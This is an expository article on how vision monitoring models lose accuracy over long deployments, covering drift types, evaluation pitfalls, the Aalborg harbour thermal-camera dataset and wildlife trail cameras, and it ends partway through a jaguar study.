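# Vision monitoring models in long deployments: how accuracy drifts, how drift is detected and how accuracy is maintained

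## What changes in front of a camera, and how the loss of accuracy is measured

A vision monitoring model is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that analyses a stream of images from one or more cameras. It may count people on a pavement, draw a box around each lorry on a motorway, name the species in a wildlife photograph or match a face to a list. Installations range from a single thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, to networks of hundreds of motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and many run for years.

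Developers train a vision monitoring model on images that people have labelled, then install it. If nobody changes its parameters after installation, it is a frozen model. The camera's images keep changing as trees lose their leaves, technicians swap lamps and dirt builds up on the glass. A frozen model usually makes more mistakes as new images differ more from its training images. The operator may not find out for a long time, because nobody labels the new images in normal operation.

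### From the sensor to the output

Each pixel on a camera's sensor records how much light reaches it, and the camera processes these raw numbers into a usable picture. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The camera subtracts the reading that its sensor gives in darkness. It fills in missing colours (demosaicing), since each pixel usually sits behind a filter for one colour only, and rescales the colour channels so that grey objects come out grey (white balance). After a further colour correction, it sharpens edges, smooths out noise and applies a curve that brightens the dark tones (gamma correction). Manufacturers tuned these steps for human viewers, and another brand of camera may use different settings.

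Software then shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts, sometimes drastically. In *SeaTurtleID2022*, Adam, Čermák and colleagues (2024) used 8,729 underwater photographs of 438 loggerhead turtles off the Greek island of Zakynthos. The photographs averaged 5,269 by 3,564 pixels, and their network took in 224 by 224. A turtle's head that covered about 635 by 554 pixels in the original covered only about 27 by 35 after shrinking.

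The model uses the reduced picture to compute features, which are measurements that summarise the image. People design handcrafted features, such as the normalised edge gradient, which records the strength and direction of edges after evening out differences in brightness. SIFT, a handcrafted method that Adam and colleagues tried on the turtles, finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the pattern of light and dark around each. The program then counts how many points two photographs have in common. A neural network produces learned features by adjusting millions of internal numbers during training until its measurements separate the labelled examples well. In the turtle study, a trained network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, such that two photographs of the same turtle should give similar lists, and the program named the turtle in the most similar training photograph.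 Researchers disagree about which type of feature lasts longer in a changing scene.

The last stage converts features into an answer. A classifier gives each possible label a score. A detector proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a box counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the targets but raises more false alarms.

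### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that image together with that label. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a set of test datasets for change over time, attach a separate distribution P_t to each moment t. Distribution drift means that P_t, at some time after installation, differs from the distribution that supplied the training images. Probability theory allows two ways of breaking up the joint distribution:

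P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of images, P(y) is the mix of labels, P(y | x) is the probability that label y is correct for image x, and P(x | y) is the range of appearances within class y.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a city replaces its street lamps, cars may look bluer at night, but their correct label is still "car". Oala and colleagues created a dataset that isolates this kind of shift. They put 1,488 raw sensor measurements from a microscope and a drone through twelve versions of the processing chain, which produced 17,856 pictures. The twelve pictures from each measurement differ only in processing, so they share the same correct label. Oala and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of adding random noise to finished pictures, because it may produce pictures that no camera would.

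Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, if deer leave a valley in November, a wildlife camera there records fewer of them, but the deer it does record look the same as in October.

Concept shift changes P(y | x). For example, a council might turn a loading bay into a bus stop without altering anything in view of a camera that flags illegally parked cars. The correct label for a picture of a van in the bay then changes from "allowed" to "violation". Checking the images alone cannot reveal this change, so somebody has to supply new labels.

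Outdoors, these changes mostly arrive together. The first snow alters the background and drives some animals downhill on the same night. Authors also use the terms for these changes loosely. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) surveyed the literature in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* and found the same term used with several definitions and the same definition given several names. *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Its data are photographs of succulent plants over 47 months. The plants change colour with the seasons but keep their species names, which is covariate shift in the vocabulary above.

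Drift does not always reduce accuracy. Bayram and colleagues point out that a change in the data does not always affect the predictions, so a procedure that signals every change will sometimes raise a false alarm. For example, a lane that a model has always handled well can become wetter, darker and busier without the model missing any detections.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The turtle photographs show both sudden and gradual drift. Adam and colleagues took them with a compact camera until 2013, with a better camera and a fisheye lens from 2014, and with an added flash from 2018. Each switch altered the colours and sharpness of all later pictures at once, which is sudden drift. The turtles' colouring and scratches changed slowly, which is gradual drift, while the outlines of the scales on their heads stayed the same for years. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses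 "gradual" only for a period in which the new situation becomes steadily more common than the old, and "incremental" for a slow passage through in-between states with no clear boundary. By these definitions, a fleet changing over to new vans one by one would be gradual drift, and a growing hedge would be incremental drift.

In recurring drift, earlier conditions return, as darkness does every night and foliage every summer. Ye and colleagues use "periodic" for returns at regular intervals, such as their seasonal colours, and "recurring" for irregular ones, but the practical consequences for a camera are much alike. A model trained only on June daylight may fail every evening and recover every morning, while its weekly average shows a modest, steady loss. A test that runs from March to August cannot show how the model performs in December. Recurring drift also complicates the obvious repair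 of retraining on recent images. Bayram and colleagues describe the tension between replacing outdated knowledge and keeping knowledge that will be useful again, such as what a model learned from summer images and may need in April after adapting to winter.

### The scores, and how rarity alone can spoil one of them

For a model that detects whether an image contains a target, such as a person on a railway track, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of images with a target that the model flags. Specificity is the share of images without a target that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain a target. Sensitivity and specificity each describe the model's behaviour on one kind of image, while precision also depends on how often each kind appears.

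Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 analyses 10,000 images in a busy season and another 10,000 in a quiet one.

| | Target in 10% of images | Target in 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Plain accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |

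The model is the same in both columns, and so is the appearance of every class. Only the target has become rarer. Yet in the quiet season more than five alarms in six are false, and a guard who responds to each of them will probably soon stop doing so. In general, with π for the share of images that contain the target:

precision = (sensitivity · π) / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))

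The same calculation is easier to remember in odds. An alarm from this model multiplies the odds that a target is present by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 5.5. To keep precision at 67% in the quiet season, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%, or 45 false alarms in 9,900 empty images instead of 495.

Plain accuracy, the share of all images on which the answer is right, went up slightly while this happened, and a program that never raised an alarm would score 99% in the quiet season. Balanced accuracy guards against this by computing accuracy for each class separately and then averaging, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. This is especially important for wildlife data. In *WildlifeReID-10k*, Adam, Čermák and colleagues (2024) found that the most photographed 1% of individuals in their larger collection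 of animal photographs supplied 19% of the images, while 56% of the individuals in the test set had a single image each. A model could do well on plain accuracy by recognising a few heavily photographed animals.

Weighting every class equally can hide errors in a class that makes up a large share of the images. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports an example, although its images are malicious computer files drawn as pictures, not camera images. A network correctly classified 97.1% of the images from 25 malware families but only 64.5% of those in a leftover class called "Other", which made up 4% of the training images and 29% of the validation images. With "Other" included, plain accuracy fell to 87.7%, which is the figure that matters to an operator who has to handle every image. Balanced accuracy was still 95.8%, because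 "Other" was only one of 26 classes.

Detectors need a score that also covers the position of the box. Position is usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size scores 0.5 if it sits a third of its width too far to one side, and 0.75 if it is off by a seventh. The tester chooses an overlap threshold and counts a detection as correct only above it. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is mAP, which runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. Some papers report mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and others average it over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The average is much lower for the same detector, so the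 two numbers are not comparable. Because mAP depends on precision, it can also fall when targets become rarer, for the reason shown in the table above.

### Why a random split hides drift

The usual test procedure in machine learning hides drift, so it is a poor way to estimate from a year of labelled images how well a model will do on the same camera next year. The procedure is to shuffle the images, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. Yao and colleagues write the training data as a weighted mixture of the distributions at different times, Σ λ_t P_t, and the test data as another mixture with its own weights. Shuffling gives the two mixtures the same weights, so January, for example, makes up the same share of both. The test distribution then equals the training distribution, and drift cannot show up in the score. A time-ordered evaluation puts all of the training weight on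 images up to a cut-off date and all of the test weight on images after it.

Shuffling images into training and test sets causes a further problem when the images come in groups. Wildlife cameras take a burst of three to more than ten frames when something moves, and *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) notes that the frames of one burst show the same animal against nearly the same background, seconds apart. If a burst is split between the two sets, the model is tested on images almost identical to ones it was trained on. The study therefore puts all the frames of a burst in the same set.

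Adam and colleagues measured the combined effect on their turtles. They held out whole days, about a fifth of the total, as a test set, and trained a network to identify individual turtles from the remaining days. Then they reshuffled each turtle's photographs between training and test in the same proportions and trained the same kind of network again. These are the shares of test photographs to which each network gave the right name:

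| Input to the network | Random split | Whole days held out |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 59.4% | 17.1% |
| Flippers only | 66.0% | 12.2% |
| Turtle, cropped | 80.5% | 34.7% |
| Head, cropped | 87.2% | 69.2% |

A further experiment traced the extra accuracy under the random split to the backgrounds of the photographs. When Adam and colleagues blanked out the turtle and left only the background, the network trained on the random split still identified the right turtle in 45.1% of cases, compared with 3.9% when whole days were held out. Photographs from one dive share the seabed and the colour of the water, so under the random split the network could identify a turtle by matching the place and date.

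The supplement to *SeaTurtleID2022* (2024) repeats the comparison with a different training method and five network designs. All five scored between 25 and 37 points lower with whole days held out than with a random split. The random split also ranked two of the networks in the wrong order. It put ViT-Base four points ahead of ConvNeXt-B, but ConvNeXt-B led by two when whole days were held out. On other animals the gap ranged from 30.1% against 2.1% for giraffes and zebras to 98.9% against 91.1% for macaque faces. The supplement also groups pairs of photographs of the same turtle by the time between them. The program matched 53.5% of the pairs taken on the same day and 2.5% of those taken more than a year apart.

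These gaps don't measure drift alone. The held-out days in the turtle study are not all later than the training days, so the main comparison measures the loss of accuracy on a different day, whether earlier or later. Near-duplicates account for an unknown part of that loss. In the malware study, the network scored 45% on random splits and 21% on a split by date, but the dated split also cut the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set from about 18% to 2.3%. The study attributes the difference in scores to both effects. Leakage can inflate a score even when no time has passed. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a detector of wheat heads reached an mAP of 0.80 on randomly chosen validation images and 0.615 on a separate test set. Keeping similar images on the same side of the split lowered the validation mAP to 0.70 and barely changed the test mAP, at 0.625.

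The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Adam and colleagues also trained six models to outline turtles and their body parts, and tested them on held-out days and, after training on photographs from 2010 to 2018, on photographs from 2020 to 2022. The mAP was about 0.04 lower on the later years than on the held-out days. Nearly all of that drop came from heads, where the score was 0.10 to 0.12 lower, while the score for whole turtles hardly changed. The two tests use different photographs, so some of the difference may come from which pictures each test included. Still, the average drop would have been a poor guide for anyone who needed the heads, which are the best part for identifying a turtle.

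Yao and colleagues use a cleaner design. They set aside a tenth of the examples from each training period (a fifth for their hospital records), score the model on those, and then score the same model on later periods, reporting both the average and the worst period. Across five datasets, performance dropped by an average of 20%. Earlier work such as *WILDS* (2020) had found substantial losses in ten datasets, but often because the location changed, for instance to a new set of wildlife cameras. Only two of the five datasets consist of images (American school portraits and satellite pictures), and the benchmark included only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially over time. A camera in a warehouse with constant lighting may therefore lose far less than 20%.

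Even then, the later months may simply be harder for a model of any age, with more fog or more crowding. Yao and colleagues also train a separate model at each point in time and test each one on the periods that follow, which yields a grid of scores. Comparing models of different ages on the same month of images keeps the difficulty of the test constant, so the remaining difference in accuracy comes from the age of the training data.

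## A thermal camera on the Aalborg harbour front

Researchers from Aalborg University and Milestone Systems, a Danish video-software company, fixed one thermal camera above the Aalborg harbour front and recorded from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021. Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) published the recordings in *Seasons in Drift* as the Long-term Thermal Drift (LTD) dataset and used them to test six models trained only on February footage. Because the camera and its view stayed the same, differences between months come from the weather, the people and vehicles passing through, and the way the camera turns heat into a picture.

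### How a relative thermal camera turns heat into grey

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it works in complete darkness. The Aalborg camera hangs about six metres above the ground and records wavelengths between 8 and 14 micrometres, where warmer surfaces give off more radiation than cooler ones. An absolute thermal camera converts each reading into a temperature, so a surface at 20°C always gets the same value. A relative thermal camera spreads its shades of grey between the weakest and strongest radiation in view. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) points out that relative cameras are much cheaper, and that an absolute scale can suppress detail when everything in view has nearly the same temperature. Most security cameras, including the one in Aalborg, are therefore relative.

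A simplified formula shows what follows from this. If T is the temperature of a surface, and the picture has 256 shades from 0 (black) to 255 (white), then

shade = 255 · (T − T_coldest) / (T_warmest − T_coldest)

Real cameras measure radiation and may apply a more complicated curve, but the straight line is enough to show the effect. The temperatures below are made up for illustration.

| | Winter night | Spring afternoon | Summer afternoon |
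|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest and warmest surface in view | −10°C, 25°C | 5°C, 35°C | 18°C, 48°C |
| Ground | −2°C | 20°C | 42°C |
| Person's clothes | 8°C | 20°C | 32°C |
| Shade of the ground | 58 | 128 | 204 |
| Shade of the clothes | 131 | 128 | 119 |

A person appears in nearly the same middle grey all year, while the ground goes from dark in winter to light in summer, so the person is brighter than the ground in winter and darker in summer. In between, the person's clothes match the ground and the outline almost disappears, which engineers call thermal crossover. *Descriptor LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset LYNRED MDS* (2026) repeats the usual argument for finding pedestrians with thermal cameras, that a body at 36.6°C stands out from its surroundings. The argument is weaker for clothed people on sunlit paving, because the camera mostly records the surface of their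 clothes. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, lists an earlier set of 2,941 thermal images from Aalborg University, 107 of them tagged "similar temperature" and 72 tagged "opposite temperature".

A relative camera can also make the same person look different in the same weather. If a lorry with an exhaust at 80°C drives into the winter scene above, the scale stretches to cover −10°C to 80°C. The clothes drop from shade 131 to 51 and the ground from 58 to 23, so the difference between them shrinks from 73 shades to 28. The Aalborg camera also recalibrated itself at intervals, and according to *Who Cares about the Weather?* (2023), a later study of the same recordings, the same scene in similar weather could look slightly different before and after a recalibration.

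All of this is covariate shift, as defined in the first section, because a person should still be labelled a person whatever their shade in the image. A neural network can nevertheless depend heavily on contrast. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark that alters infrared test images by computer, includes a detector fine-tuned on infrared images. It scored 93.7 out of 100 on unaltered images and 0.0 on images with changed contrast. Mixing its parameters with those from before fine-tuning, with a weight of 0.2 on the fine-tuned ones, raised the scores to 93.9 and 50.6. The harbour recordings show how much real contrast changes, rather than artificial ones, reduce accuracy.

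### Eight calendar months from two different years

The LTD dataset contains 298 hours of video at a resolution of 384 by 288 pixels, with a two-minute clip for every half hour of the day. The Danish Meteorological Institute supplied weather data at ten-minute intervals, including temperature, humidity, precipitation, wind and solar radiation. Nikolov and colleagues describe the dataset as covering eight months, January to August, but the recordings from January to April are from 2021 and those from June to August are from 2020.

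When a model is trained on images from February 2021 and tested on images from August 2020, the test images are about six months older than the training images. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses in a different season at the same place, and is not a time-ordered evaluation. If something changed permanently at the harbour in autumn 2020, such as the lighting or the paving, the test couldn't separate that change from the effect of the season.

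Nikolov and colleagues chose February for training because it was the coldest month, and made one training set each from the coldest day (13 February), the week of 13 to 20 February and the whole month. They tested on another cold month (January), a moderate one (April) and the warmest (August). They chose frames spread as widely as possible over time and temperature to avoid filling the sets with near-identical images.

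### Six models trained on February

Two of the six models are detectors trained to find people. YOLOv5 predicts all its boxes in a single pass over the image, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies each one. The other four models need no labelled boxes. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller code, then rebuilds the image from it. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training set and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. Its error is the squared difference between original and rebuilt pixels, averaged over the image.

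Nikolov and colleagues used a simple autoencoder with five layers on each side and a more elaborate one called VQVAE2. They added two versions of MNAD, a network that people use to spot unusual events and that stores typical patterns in a memory. One version rebuilds the current frame, and the other predicts it from the four frames before. These are the results after training on the whole of February, which had an average temperature of −0.5°C and an average humidity of 85%:

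| | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | −0.5°C | 4.5°C | 16.9°C |
| Average humidity | 90% | 97% | 79% |
| YOLOv5, mAP at overlap 0.5 | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| Faster R-CNN, mAP at overlap 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Simple autoencoder, error | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| VQVAE2, error | 0.0021 | 0.0039 | 0.0035 |
| MNAD rebuilding, error | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
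| MNAD predicting, error | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

YOLOv5 lost almost two fifths of its score between January and April, and Faster R-CNN lost three fifths. Both did about as badly in April as in August, although April was on average only five degrees warmer than February and August was more than seventeen degrees warmer. Thermal crossover may explain this, since people are hard to see when the ground is close to the temperature of their clothes and may become easier to see again, as dark figures, in the heat. Nikolov and colleagues did not test this.

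The version of MNAD that predicts frames had almost the same error in every month. It works from four frames taken moments earlier, so its input always shows the current season's background. Nikolov and colleagues attribute the steady error to connections in the network that pass the background through almost unchanged. Monitoring this error would not have revealed the detectors' decline.

Labelling boxes takes time, so Nikolov and colleagues trained each detector on only 100 frames and tested it on 100 frames per month. With so little data, the difference of 0.003 between YOLOv5's scores in April and August is not meaningful, though a drop of 0.3 is too large to come from the choice of frames alone. The paper concludes that training on images from a week or a month gave better and more stable models than training on images from one day, in every case. This was true of the two autoencoders,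 which had 5,000 frames from each period, but the detector scores don't support it. YOLOv5 trained on 100 frames from 13 February scored 0.801, 0.539 and 0.524 in the three test months, higher each time than when it was trained on the week or the month. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern. The differences are at most 0.085 and could be noise.

The test has no model both trained and scored on April data, so any drop in accuracy in April could come from drift or from a harder test set. The retraining experiment below partly resolves this.

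### Weather explains the images better than the mistakes

To find out what drives the decline, Nikolov and colleagues correlated each model's results with the weather, the time of day and the amount of movement in view. They used the error for the four models without boxes and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, for the detectors. The correlations below run from 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), and an asterisk marks a value that was not statistically significant.

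| | Temperature | Humidity | Day or night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder, error | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| VQVAE2, error | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| MNAD rebuilding, error | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MNAD predicting, error | 0.11* | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| YOLOv5, F1 score | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.05* |
| Faster R-CNN, F1 score | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

In a linear fit, temperature accounts for about 46% of the variation in the simple autoencoder's error but only about 7% in YOLOv5's score (these shares are the squared correlations). This is probably because an autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, so a brighter background raises its error even when every person is easy to see. Wind and precipitation correlated only weakly with any model's results. Movement in view mattered most for the version of MNAD that predicts frames, with a correlation of 0.68, presumably because a crowd is harder to predict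 than an empty quay.

Every correlation in the paper is positive, although the detectors' scores should fall under the conditions that raise the autoencoders' error. The figures are probably unsigned magnitudes, so they do not show whether humid weather helps or harms. Johansen and colleagues later tested detectors on a larger set of labels from the same camera and found that scores fell as temperature rose and improved as humidity rose. They suggest that damp weather tends to bring full cloud cover, which evens out the picture, while patchy sunshine makes it uneven.

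Nikolov and colleagues also applied Granger causality tests, which measure whether past values of one series help to predict another. Temperature passed all three versions of the test for the two autoencoders and for the MNAD variant that reconstructs frames. It passed one version for YOLOv5 and none for Faster R-CNN. These results add little to the correlations, because Granger tests suit measurements taken at regular intervals, and these frames come from three separate months and were deliberately spread out.

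### From autoencoder error to an alarm on 5 March

An operator could compute an autoencoder's error on every frame without labelling anything. Nikolov and colleagues built a drift detector on this idea, which differs from the statistical tests on batches of images in the later section on chest X-rays. It works as follows:

1. Train the simple autoencoder on February, and record its error on the training frames.
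2. Describe each frame by four numbers, namely the error, the temperature, the humidity and whether it is day or night.
3. Fit two outlier models to the February numbers. An isolation forest cuts the data at random places again and again, and treats a point as an outlier if a few cuts are enough to separate it from the rest. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the points and treats anything outside as an outlier.
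4. Apply both models to every day of the recordings, and look for the first run of seven consecutive days with a large concentration of outliers in both.

The run began on 5 March. Nikolov and colleagues then added frames from the week starting that day to the February training set and retrained the models. Each detector received 100 March frames in addition to its 100 from February.

| mAP at overlap 0.5 | January | April | August |
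|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, February only | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5, February and March week | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN, February only | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN, February and March week | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

They retrained VQVAE2 and both versions of MNAD in the same way, each with 5,000 extra frames. The MNAD version that rebuilds frames improved most, with its April error falling from 0.0041 to 0.0015. The paper reports an average improvement of 25%, which mixes percentage cuts in rebuilding error with percentage gains in mAP.

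Retraining improved the scores, but the experiment does not establish that the drift detector picked a good moment for it, because no control adds the same number of frames from some other week. Doubling a training set of 100 images would probably help whatever the source of the extra images, and the January scores suggest that this happened. January was as cold as February, so the March images should have added little information about it, yet YOLOv5 gained 0.076 there and Faster R-CNN 0.059. If extra data in general accounts for gains of that size, the March images in particular account for about 0.10 of YOLOv5's gain of 0.178 in April and about 0.05 of its gain of 0.128 in August. Nothing is left for them to account for with Faster R-CNN in August. The subtraction is crude, since a score near 0.8 has less room to rise than one near 0.5. A proper control would retrain one copy on 100 additional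 February frames and others on 100 frames from several arbitrary weeks, and compare them all with the copy that received the week of 5 March.

The drift detector's alarm may also have been mostly a response to temperature. It learned February's temperatures as normal, and March was on average more than four degrees warmer. Any warm spell would look like an outlier, whether or not the images had become harder for the vision models. Nikolov and colleagues did not test the procedure without weather data or with weather data alone, and they did not report how often it would raise an alarm while accuracy was still good. They report that the simple autoencoder's error correlated strongly with the results of every other model except Faster R-CNN, one of only two models in the study that detect people. A high error is therefore at best a reason to label a few recent frames and check accuracy on them.

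### The 2022 challenge

Johansen and colleagues later labelled far more of the recordings and invited other teams to compete on them. The extended set has 1,689 clips from 188 days, with boxes around people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. People make up 85% of the boxes and motorcycles about 0.5%. Nearly all the boxes around people are small, with fewer than 1,024 pixels. Competitors trained on a day, a week or the whole of February and had to detect objects in the other eight months from January to September. The score was mAP averaged over the ten overlap thresholds, with more weight on months further from February, so it cannot be compared with the scores above.

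The challenge paper gives the training day as 13 February 2020 but the recording period as 14 May 2020 to 30 April 2021. The official data page, ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*, gives the same dates. The only February in that period is in 2021, so the training day was almost certainly 13 February 2021. The error may come from an earlier collection made in February 2020, from which Nikolov and colleagues had also used 51 validation images.

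A team called GroundTruth won all three tracks. The baseline was YOLOv5 with its default settings.

| Training data | Winner, weighted mAP | Baseline, weighted mAP |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.280 | 0.087 |
| One week | 0.324 | 0.159 |
| One month | 0.338 | 0.196 |

Extending the training images from a day to a week helped more than extending them from a week to a month. The runner-up team, heboyong, used only the week's images on the month track because adding more had not improved its results. Johansen and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images matters much more than their number. The winner averaged the parameters of several trained networks and linked boxes across neighbouring frames, so that a confident detection in one frame could support a weak one in the next. These techniques raise scores in any season, so a higher average does not prove that a model resists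 drift better. On the month track, the winner and the baseline both lost about 0.16 between January and July, which left the winner with 62% of its January score and the baseline with 47%.

The table below gives the month-track scores in the order in which the camera recorded the test images. Training took place on February 2021.

| | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 0.303 | 0.156 |
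| June 2020 | 0.293 | 0.154 |
| July 2020 | 0.257 | 0.144 |
| August 2020 | 0.311 | 0.194 |
| September 2020 | 0.478 | 0.183 |
| January 2021 | 0.414 | 0.307 |
| March 2021 | 0.373 | 0.285 |
| April 2021 | 0.341 | 0.204 |

The winner did better on September, five months from its training data, than on January or March, the months next to the training data. It did worst on July, although May and June were further away in time. Accuracy therefore does not always fall as the time between training and use grows. An operator who expects a steady decline and retrains on a fixed schedule could use labels in a month when the model is doing well.

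The September result deserves some caution, because the baseline did not recover in that month. September was the runners-up's worst month on the day track, at 0.142, but their best on the week track, at 0.466. Johansen and colleagues do not explain the jump. Part of the reason may be that the standard scoring software leaves a class out of a month's average if the class does not appear in that month's images. The runners-up reported low scores on bicycles and motorcycles, so if the September test images had no motorcycles, for example, the average would rise even if the model detected people no better.

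### Models that take account of the weather

If temperature changes how people look, a detector might do better by estimating the temperature and adjusting for it. *Who Cares about the Weather?* tested this on the extended labels. The researchers added a branch to YOLOv5 that estimates the temperature, the humidity or the time of day from the image, and used the branch's internal values to scale and shift the features that YOLOv5 uses to predict boxes. They also tried a less direct connection in two detectors of another type, DETR.

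The results were mostly negative. Plain YOLOv5 scored an mAP of 0.604 at overlap 0.5 and missed 34.2% of objects. With the temperature branch it scored 0.584 and missed 32.2%, so it found slightly more objects but raised more false alarms. The humidity and time-of-day branches made YOLOv5 worse on both measures. The paper's conclusion reports a consistent fall in missed objects, but only the temperature branch produced one in all three detectors. Even that gain is doubtful for YOLOv5, because a pretrained version without a weather branch missed 32.4%. YOLOv5's temperature estimates were off by about seven degrees on average, and the paper suggests that the camera's recalibration makes the link between picture and temperature too noisy to learn. The training set covered every season, so the experiment did not test whether a weather branch helps in a season absent from the training data.

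In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) sort images by appearance, without using weather data. One network summarises how an image looks, and a small router uses the summary to choose which of several specialised networks process it. Each specialist starts its training on one group of similar-looking images. The router activates the fewest specialists whose combined probability passes a fixed threshold. Aakerberg and colleagues report higher peak accuracy and a more consistent ranking from month to month than with a single larger network. Such a router can respond to changes that a weather record would miss, such as a hot lorry or a recalibration, but it can choose only among existing specialists.

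Their main test used LTDv2, the current version of the dataset, which still comes from one camera at one harbour. Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025) report that it has more than a million frames recorded over nine months, with almost seven million boxes in four classes and a weather record for each clip. These totals match the 1,069,247 frames and 6,868,067 boxes that Nikolov and colleagues give on their project page for the extended 2022 set, so the newer release is probably the same material in a more usable form.

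A second competition ran on LTDv2 from October to December 2025. The RWS workshop's *Challenge* (2025) announced that entries would be scored on consistency over time as well as overall mAP. Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, report 60 registered participants and 14 teams in the final phase, and still find errors that depend on the month. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, used YOLOv11, a later YOLO detector. Because the images are grey, they left out the random colour changes that developers usually apply to training images, but kept random changes in brightness. Their weighted score was 0.448, against 0.429 for the official baseline. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, their mAP was 0.610 in February and 0.438 in April, the month in which Faster R-CNN had done worst five years earlier.

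The later detectors have not removed the seasonal differences, and results from another thermal task suggest that a better network alone may not do so. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared YOLO-family detectors across several public thermal drone datasets and found that the choice of training data affected accuracy more than the network's design or size. Even the best combinations missed more than 40% of the drones. The causes included thermal crossover, target size and background.

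## Trail cameras at Texas watering holes, 2017 to 2019

The Texas Parks and Wildlife Department monitors wildlife with trail cameras aimed at artificial fountains where animals drink. A trail camera stays in one place for months and usually takes a picture when its sensor detects movement or heat. Wind and rising warm air can also trigger it, so many pictures contain no animal, and someone has to look through them all. Researchers at Texas Tech University built a vision monitoring model to sort the pictures. Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues describe it in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020).

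The system has two stages. One neural network separates pictures with animals from empty ones, and a second looks for birds in the pictures with animals. The animal stage had an overall sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 96%. The bird stage had a sensitivity above 93% and a specificity of 92%, and its bounding boxes had an average intersection over union of 68%. A person needs more than eight hours to review 1,000 pictures, at about 30 seconds each, while the system needs about eight minutes.

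By the precision formula in the first section, 72% of the animal stage's positive answers are correct if one picture in ten contains an animal, but only 19% are correct if one in a hundred does.

### The fountain as a false animal

Training on existing collections of labelled wildlife pictures would have saved a lot of labelling, but networks trained on them classified nearly every empty picture from the Texas cameras as containing an animal. Moallem and colleagues digitally removed the fountain from the pictures and ran the network again. The error disappeared, which is good evidence that the fountain caused it. The likely reason is that most wildlife cameras overlook grass, trees and bare ground, where a compact object that stands out is nearly always an animal.

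Natural objects can cause the same mistake. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) describes a detector that marked a dark patch of ice as a harbour seal in a drone image, apparently because the edge of the patch curved like a seal's body. The problem is common enough that MegaDetector, a general detector of animals, people and vehicles in wildlife pictures, includes a tool for it. The *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination package* searches the detector's output for likely repeated false positives, such as a branch that it keeps classifying as an animal. A fountain would be an obvious candidate, but at a watering hole the operator would have to check the results carefully, because real animals stand in front of the fountain too.

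If an experimenter removes the fountain by covering it with a black rectangle, a network might react to the rectangle as a strange object, which would affect the result. The seal study recommends inpainting, in which software fills the gap with plausible surroundings, because the edited picture still looks like one the camera could have taken.

In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 existing methods for recognising individual animals on photographs of 31 jaguars from the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil. Each method tried to match 371 test photographs in two versions, one with the jaguar replaced by inpainted background and one showing only the jaguar. The score was a form of mAP that measures how high the correct matches rank. If the ratio of the background score to the jaguar score is above 1, the method identified jaguars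 better from the background alone than from the jaguar.

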